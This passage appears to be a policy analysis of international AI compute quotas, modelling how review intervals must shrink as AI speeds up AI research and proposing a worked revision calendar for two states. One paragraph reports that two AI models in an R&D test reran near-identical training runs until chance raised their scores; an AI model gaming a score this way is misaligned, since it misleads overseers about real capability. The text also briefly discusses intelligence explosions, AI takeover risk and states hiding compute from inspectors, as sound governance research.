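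Exports could also change the starting ratio. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so measured by TPP, the sale would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

### Equal limits, corrected limits and shares

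Equal limits are the easiest to explain, and neither government has to admit to being second. But they would hardly bind both countries at once. In the earlier example, the United States has 18 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. If each could have 10 million, the United States would have to switch off 8 million, and China would need nine years to fill its quota at Huawei's 2026 rate of production. If each could have 2 million, the United States would lose almost nine-tenths of its compute. It's hard to imagine an American government agreeing to either limit.

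A correction by state would aim for equal capability instead. In the earlier example, where A's chips are 3.3 times as good as B's and its software is twice as efficient, A would get one chip for every 6.6 of B's. This comes closest to what parties seeking parity want. But it needs a good estimate of each side's secret software, and each side would have a reason to look less efficient than it was. The correction would also shrink whenever Huawei made a better chip, so China would lose quota by making progress. Because methods spread within months, a correction for software could be wrong soon after the parties agreed on it.

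The third option is to fix each state's share of a total and revise only the total. If the shares are 90% and 10% and better software requires a two-thirds cut, both states' quotas fall by two-thirds. Reviewers never have to discuss how to divide the total, which makes frequent reviews much more practical. The shares should be in TPP, because shares of chips or megawatts would change in value with each new chip generation.

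National shares of compute don't determine the relative size of the largest projects, however. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the leading Chinese laboratory has less than 29% of its country's compute, a pooled Chinese project would be larger than the leading American laboratory, despite the nine-to-one ratio. The agreement would then also need to limit individual projects.

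The political objection is more serious. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that puts it "permanently in second place", and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. A fixed 10% share is such a deal. Still, China would compare it with having no deal. If Huawei's output falls to around 1% of Nvidia's, a tenth of the total is generous, at least for the rest of the decade. Chan also reports that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building the most advanced system. They would therefore be less concerned about the largest training runs, but would still care about having enough compute to run models.

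A government can accept being behind for years and still refuse a treaty that would prevent it from catching up. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030, and Epoch AI estimates that in an optimistic scenario it would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. A treaty that held China to a tenth of the total would look far worse to its government then than it does now.

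Changing the shares on a schedule could answer much of this objection with only a modest loss to the United States. If China's share rose from 10% to 20% over five years and the total stayed at 20 million, China's allowance would double to 4 million while America's fell by 11%, from 18 million to 16 million. The United States would still have four times China's allowance. It would probably insist that each increase depend on a year of successful inspections, and China would probably ask for a promise that the increases continue after the fifth year.

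## Shortening the interval when AI speeds up AI research

A five-year schedule, like the one for raising China's share, works only if reviewers can keep revising the total as software improves. AI may make these revisions much harder. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the laboratories that build them. If that work produces better software, the laboratories get AI that is more capable or cheaper to run, and that AI does more research. Each interval between reviews might then have to be shorter than the last.

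### The feedback model

Whether progress accelerates without more hardware depends mainly on the returns to software research, r. Epoch AI defines r by what happens when researchers double all the effort they have ever put in. If software efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. In general:

**software efficiency = (cumulative research effort)^r**

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. But the chips now supply research effort twice as fast, so:

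**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2**

If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress is steady. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. In the table, the first doubling takes 110 days, as it does when software improves tenfold a year:

| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 days | 220 | 440 | 880 | 1,760 |
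| 1 | 110 days | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 days | 78 | 55 | 39 | 27 |

For parties with a tolerance of 2, these are also the intervals between reviews. When r is 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in about a year. That is impossible, so some limit the model leaves out would have to slow the doublings.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI, so it's unclear whether the loop would accelerate or slow down. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that the estimates assume threefold software progress a year. Because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, assuming tenfold progress instead would multiply the estimates by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, which would raise an estimate of 0.5 to just above 1.

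### The compute bottleneck

Epoch AI also gives a reason to think the estimates are too high. Much of the measured progress may come from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. The estimates attribute those gains to researchers, although it took larger runs to produce them. Laboratories also need large experiments to learn which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many methods that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A compute quota would further limit both the larger training runs and the large experiments.

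AI researchers might still find methods that work at any scale. Epoch AI doubts that these are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already. Better data is a more promising route, because a lab may be able to write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning without training larger models. Epoch AI's review concludes that an explosive acceleration is less likely than its author used to think. It still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year, which would mean efficiency doubling every 22 days.

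### Tests of automated research

AI can't yet do all of AI research by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the human technique. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, and both wrote in their notes that this would inflate their results.

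Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still didn't match it, so both coming up with an idea and carrying it out seem to be difficult for AI. But the test covers only one technique, and laboratories have since released stronger models.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions and asked the people who had originally studied them to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the team, part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, had recorded its predictions before the runs. A repeat with a different model and software setup failed in the same ways.

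AI does much better when a task has a clear score. Vals AI gives models one H100 and 24 hours of experiments to compress a dataset as far as they can. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 1.2505 bits per byte, within 1% of the reference program's 1.2435. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was 9% behind.

### The pace inside laboratories

AI can shorten the interval between quota revisions long before it replaces researchers. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate relies on Anthropic's private version of the ECI,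 which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analyzing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

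METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that this compute explains part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments could still contribute to it.

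Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the record ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

The laboratories publish their own figures. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. In June, Anthropic said that humans made less than 10% of the decisions about research direction. None of these figures is a good basis for a quota. Token counts measure how much researchers use AI, and a model could make most of the decisions without speeding up progress.

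Better measurements are getting harder to obtain. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff about how much AI helped them and concluded that the answers were weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR (2026) also began a controlled trial in August 2025 to compare developers' work with and without AI, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who refused probably benefit most from AI, so the trial is likely to understate the speedup. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which is the problem a review body would face.

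### When reviews can't keep up

Let m be the number of times faster that software progress becomes, measured on a logarithmic scale. The review interval then shrinks by the same factor:

**T = ln k / (m × ln g)**

If m is 4, tenfold progress a year becomes 10^4, or 10,000-fold, and an interval of 3.6 months shrinks to about 27 days. The table assumes a tolerance of 2:

| Speedup (m) | Yearly progress, starting from 3× | Interval | Yearly progress, starting from 10× | Interval |
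|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 230 days | 10× | 110 days |
| 2 | 9× | 115 days | 100× | 55 days |
| 4 | 81× | 58 days | 10,000× | 27 days |
| 10 | 59,000× | 23 days | 10 billion× | 11 days |

If nobody notices the speedup, the parties hold the next review on the old date. By then the drift has reached k^m, where k is the tolerance and m is the speedup. With a tolerance of 2 and a fourfold speedup, the drift is a factor of 16.

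If capability scores start growing twice as fast, software progress could have more than doubled, because scores also reflect hardware. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software used to improve tenfold a year, so effective compute grew 50-fold. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale gives 2,500-fold growth. If training compute still grows only fivefold, software must improve 500-fold, and the interval is 41 days instead of 55. That interval would be too short for the industry as a whole if Anthropic is moving faster than its rivals, or if the tenfold estimate, which dates from February 2026, already includes some of the acceleration.

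Reviews stop working when the interval is shorter than the time the parties need to measure progress and agree on a new number. If they need D years, the largest speedup they can handle is ln k / (D × ln g). The table gives that limit for three values of D. MIRI's draft treaty allows 30 days for governments to approve an emergency change, METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from its start to publication, and objections under the EU AI Act can take six months:

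| Time needed | Tolerance 2, progress 3× | Tolerance 2, progress 10× | Tolerance 10, progress 3× | Tolerance 10, progress 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.7 | 3.7 | 25.5 | 12.2 |
| 85 days | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Six months | 1.3 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

A value below 1 means the procedure is already too slow. With a tolerance of 2 and tenfold progress, an assessment as thorough as METR's would be fast enough only up to a speedup of 1.3, less than the 1.9 that METR measured. Even a 30-day procedure becomes too slow at a speedup of 3.7, and those 30 days include no time for measurement. Beyond that speedup, the parties need rules that take effect without a review, or rules that slow the research.

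### Tightening automatically when research speeds up

Anthropic already has a trigger based on research speed, although it governs the company's own safety duties and not a quota. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the trigger is met when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has.

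A quota agreement could use the same kind of trigger to switch to a faster, pre-agreed schedule of cuts, so the parties would not have to negotiate when they had the least time. A training ceiling that offsets tenfold yearly progress falls by about 17% a month. If measured progress doubled on a logarithmic scale, to a hundredfold a year, the ceiling would fall by 32% a month.

The main objection is that this depends on detecting the speedup promptly, and detection comes late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The parties could save some time by dropping the condition about causes, because a quota drifts just as fast whatever AI's share of the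 acceleration, which METR and Tadepalli disagree about.

The faster schedule would also be impractical for a limit on chips. If the limit fell 32% a month, owners would have to switch off nine-tenths of their chips within six months.

### Capping the compute used for research

A cap on research compute slows the research that causes the drift. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI's capabilities) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

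The cap depends on regular, audited disclosures in which companies classify every job they run on their chips. Capabilities research would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also made them safer, and running AI agents that help with such research. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something else, so outsiders could judge whether the classification was fair.

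Lifland argues that slowing software progress works much better than only delaying training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods while large runs are paused, the unused methods accumulate, and capabilities can jump when the runs resume. Other countries could also steal the methods before then. A quota that limits only the size of training runs has both of these risks.

In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap cuts a company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this slows software progress. If the amount of research labor stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 4.3^0.45, or 1.9. If AI agents do all the labor and run on the same capped compute, labor also falls by a factor of 4.3, and so does the rate of progress. A review interval that had shrunk to 27 days would grow to between 53 and 117 days, long enough for a fast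 review procedure.

The proposal depends on auditors being able to tell capabilities research from other work. It also needs a limit on total compute, because a company whose total grew 2.6-fold a year, the world's growth rate in the year Li measured, would outgrow the cap in about 18 months.

The main objection is that a cap slows the feedback loop without stopping it. Better software still makes the permitted 15% more productive, and if r is above 1, the doublings still get shorter, though they start later. Gan raises a separate doubt. In his model, a company that moves compute from serving customers to early safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe almost as much as it would by also cutting capabilities research. The difference from the best rule he tested is less than one percentage point. But that result holds for a particular limit on how much service customers may lose, and it depends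 on safety research being as effective as the model assumes.

### Waiting before using new models

Laboratories could instead wait before letting a new model do research. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

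A waiting period has the advantage of getting stricter automatically when progress speeds up, so nobody has to measure the rate of progress or negotiate a new number. A nine-month-old model has missed a 5.6-fold gain in efficiency if software improves tenfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain if software improves 10,000-fold a year.

The rule assumes that older models are much worse at research, but over short periods they may not be. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If each day of waiting delays ASI by about two days, as these results suggest, a nine-month wait would delay it by roughly a year and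 a half, though the relationship may not hold for waits that long.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. If the most dangerous stage lasts for six more generations of Claude, an assumption he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a cap on research compute to a waiting period, but would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period has more effect later. They also consider a freeze, which bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research. A freeze would stop better models from adding to the research, which neither a cap nor a waiting period does, but somebody would have to measure each model's capability and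 defend the choice of level.

Another objection to any measure that one country takes alone is that its lead may be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. Parrack worries less about falling behind because he thinks America's real advantage is its compute, which it would keep during a slowdown and which will matter more as AI does more of the research.

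### Restricting research, or stopping it

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods. If this worked, the parties would need to review every other limit less often. If the restriction cut software progress to a quarter of its rate on a logarithmic scale, tenfold progress a year would become 1.8-fold, and a tolerance of 2 would last more than 14 months instead of 3.6.

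That assumes governments can define forbidden research and find out who is doing it. The main difficulty is defining it. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research even for their disclosures, where a mistake changes a percentage. Under a ban, the same mistake could make a scientist's work illegal. Research also needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a government would have to supervise many more people and much smaller clusters. A ban broad enough to stop most efficiency gains would also stop work that makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools.

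The simplest rule would pause improvements to frontier models. Lifland and colleagues offer this as a stopgap, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would then not have to decide which research was permitted. Parties to a quota could make this pause the default whenever reviews came due faster than they could complete them. While they negotiated, the quota would drift only because of methods found by other developers.

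Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. An agreement that bound China would address part of that concern, but under a default halt, whichever government gained more from the delay could prolong it by refusing to agree on a new quota.

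## A worked revision calendar for two states

Governments would find a default halt easier to accept if other parts of the agreement usually responded before it was needed. The illustrative calendar below sets separate timing for four parts of an agreement between two invented states. Its numbers are assumptions.

State A owns 4 million chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, for a total of 10 million H100-equivalents. State B owns 2.5 million chips, each worth 0.8 H100s, for a total of 2 million. A chip as weak as B's is realistic, since Hudson Institute's *AI American Dream* notes that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lags behind the H100 from 2022. A's software is also twice as efficient as B's. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

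Real starting figures would be much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range two-thirds as wide as B's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind's compute. The example therefore assumes that inspectors have verified both stocks.

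### The choices, in order

Both governments want AI development to continue at a slower pace, and neither wants to lose ground to the other. They agree to let each state double the effective compute it uses for development each year, and to keep the hardware ratio between them at five to one.

The two states count chips in H100-equivalents, based on total processing performance (TPP), and include chips that their companies rent abroad. New US restrictions also target China's use of chips abroad, as Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*.

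Each state's stock stays at its starting level. This is already a severe limit, because the world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If A's stock also tripled every year, A would own 270 million H100-equivalents after three years.

A separate limit applies to development, which covers training, experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with them. It starts at 20% of each state's stock, or 2 million H100-equivalents for A and 400,000 for B, averaged over a month. Scheduled revisions cannot correct a badly chosen starting level. Four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a numerical limit on the size of a training run, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Progress of threefold a year would take more than six years to cover that factor of 1,000.

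The parties assume that software improves threefold a year, and they don't expect the development limit to slow it much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it cataloged. To let effective compute double each year while software improves threefold, the development limit has to fall by a third each year, or about 3% a month.

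Because the limit moves, drift here means the factor by which the permitted effective compute exceeds the agreed doubling. The parties tolerate a drift of 2. If progress is really tenfold, the interval formula gives them just under seven months to notice and respond.

Builders must get two years' notice of any cut in a state's stock limit, about the time it takes to build a data center in the United States. Cuts in the development limit require only one month's notice, because owners keep their chips.

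Every three months, a neutral laboratory measures software progress by training models to a fixed score with the best methods in both states, and publishes the result a month later. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification, and that work could lead to such a laboratory. If the measured drift is above 1.25, the development limit changes after a month's notice. If it is above 2, development stops on the day of publication and resumes when a corrected limit is in place.

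### The calendar

| Layer | Timing | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical measurement | Every 3 months | Neutral laboratory | Software index |
| Chip weights | Every year, on a fixed date | Technical body, by an agreed formula | H100-equivalents per chip |
| Limit on development | Monthly steps, plus corrections after a trigger | Automatic | Compute for training and research |
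| Shares | Every 3 years | Governments | Stock limits, ratio, pace |

If every assumption holds, the first three years look like this:

| | At signing | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software index | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| A's stock limit | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| B's stock limit | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| A's development limit | 2 million | 1.33 million | 889,000 | 593,000 |
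| B's development limit | 400,000 | 267,000 | 178,000 | 119,000 |
| Development as a share of stock | 20% | 13% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| A's effective compute for development | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
| B's effective compute for development | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1.6 million |

The last two rows are measured in H100-equivalents running the software A had at signing. A's advantage stays at ten to one because the index corrects for progress that both states share but not for A's original lead in software.

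The development limit gets harder to check as it shrinks. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method of disclosing compute use is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of all compute, A could hide 600,000 H100-equivalents of development. That is 30% of its limit at signing and slightly more than its entire limit after three years.

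The unused chips are a growing risk too. A government that put all its chips into development could increase its development compute fivefold if it left the agreement at signing, and 17-fold if it left three years later. The governments therefore have a reason to cut both stocks when they meet in the third year, although the two-year notice means no cut could take effect before the end of year five.

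They will also have to reconsider the ratio, given Salib's warning about a permanent second place. The ratio for development can differ from the ratio for stocks. Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research compute at, say, twice China's and use the rest for safety and security. In the example's first year, A would then have 800,000 H100-equivalents for research instead of 2 million. B would get much closer to parity in research, while A would still have five times as many H100-equivalents as B in total.

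### If software improves tenfold a year

Suppose software progress is tenfold a year from the day of signing. After three months, the laboratory finds a software index of 1.78 where the schedule assumed 1.32, a drift of 1.35. It publishes the result at the end of the fourth month, and the development limit changes at the end of the fifth, when the drift has reached 1.65. A's limit drops from 1.69 million H100-equivalents to 1.02 million, then falls by about an eighth each month instead of 3%.

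The response comes in time only if the index is accurate to within about 25%. With a measure that could be wrong by a factor of two, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the parties would have to raise the trigger to 2 to avoid false alarms. The nine-month measurement would be the first to exceed that trigger, and if the correction then took the usual two months, the drift would reach 3.

### If B's chips double in quality

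When the improvement raises the chips' ratings, no layer has to respond. Each new chip counts as 1.6 H100s instead of 0.8, so B may own half as many. The same applies if B imports better chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip China could previously buy from the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, which would fill B's stock limit, measured by TPP. A could sell B that many without changing the ratio, provided B switched off its old chips.

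Improvements that TPP doesn't measure, such as faster memory and links, are harder to deal with. Suppose B's new chips do twice the work at the same rating and go on sale just after the yearly update of chip weights. If B replaces a quarter of its stock each year, its real computing power will be 25% above its limit by the next update, and A's hardware advantage will have shrunk from 5:1 to 4:1.

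The effect on development is larger, because B can use its best chips there. Within eight months, B would have enough new chips to fill its development limit, so its drift in development would reach 2 and stay there until the weights changed. The new weights would halve the number of these chips that B could use for development. B's stock would also count as 2.5 million H100-equivalents under the new weights, and B could get back to 2 million by not replacing the chips it retires over the following year.

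The parties could shorten the delay by testing each new chip before companies install it in large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a simpler partial safeguard. It requires that any cluster be monitored if it exceeds either the computing capacity or the memory of 16 H100s. A quota that also counted both measures would catch chips with larger memories, but not those with faster links.

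### If AI speeds up research fourfold

A fourfold speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale, turns threefold yearly progress into 81-fold. If the speedup begins at signing, the drift passes the tolerance of 2 after two and a half months, before the first measurement. At that measurement, the laboratory finds a software index of 3 instead of 1.32, a difference that even a crude measure would probably detect. By the time the laboratory publishes the result, four months after signing, the drift has reached 3 and development stops. If progress had been tenfold before the speedup, the drift would have reached 15.

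Company records might provide an earlier warning. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would show which AI agent started each research job. If agents were starting many more jobs, auditors could ask the laboratory to begin its next measurement early.

A lower limit would not solve the problem for long. To hold the growth in effective compute to a doubling over a year in which software improves 81-fold, the governments would have to cut the development limit by 27% a month. After a year, A could use only 49,000 H100-equivalents for development, less than a tenth of what it might be able to hide. The governments would then have to extend the stop or restrict the research itself, and under the calendar they would have had only a few months to prepare.

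### Compared with a five-year quota and yearly talks

Suppose instead that the parties set the same development limit and left it alone until the next negotiation. The table gives the largest drift before a correction takes effect:

| Arrangement | Software 3× a year | Software 10× a year | Software 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer calendar | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Everything renegotiated yearly | 1.5 | 5 | 41 |
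| One five-year quota | 7.6 | 3,100 | More than 100 million |

Nobody should expect 81-fold progress to continue for five years, so the last figure only shows that a five-year quota has no protection against a speedup. It would also leave a hidden improvement in B's chips uncorrected until B had replaced its whole stock. Such a quota does have advantages. It needs no software index or access to laboratories, and it gives builders a firm number. If the two governments cared only about their hardware ratio, a five-year limit in TPP would be a reasonable choice.

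Yearly talks work tolerably well if progress is threefold and the talks finish on time. If one round ran six months late, the drift would be 1.8 at threefold progress and 11 at tenfold. A company with a two-year construction project would also go through two rounds of bargaining over its chips before the facility opened. The calendar needs only two such rounds in six years, but both governments have to let a technical body restrict their companies without asking either government first, and few governments have accepted anything similar.

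### Signs of failure

If a model performs better than its declared compute would suggest, its developer may have cheated or found a better method. An excess of less than about a factor of two could also be measurement error. Inspectors could ask the developer to repeat a small part of the training with the declared method and compare the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on the compute figures that developers report, so this kind of checking would have to start from scratch.

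If a state can't explain the result, the MIRI draft treaty provides a possible timetable. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the Executive Council then approves a challenge inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. Each state can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

Trade records can reveal hidden chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

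| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Owners stock up before a change | Purchases bunched in the months before a review | Count orders from the day talks begin |
| Hidden training or research | Models that outperform their declared compute | Repeat part of the training, then inspect |
| Undeclared chips | Importers' and exporters' records disagree | Trace shipments and inspect sites |
| Chip weights miss real quality | Buyers rush to one model after an update | Test that model before the next update |
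| Developers hide progress from the index | Measured drift stays just below 1.25 while public models improve quickly | Test the developers' internal models |
| The schedule assumes too little progress | Repeated emergency revisions, all downward | Raise the assumed rate |
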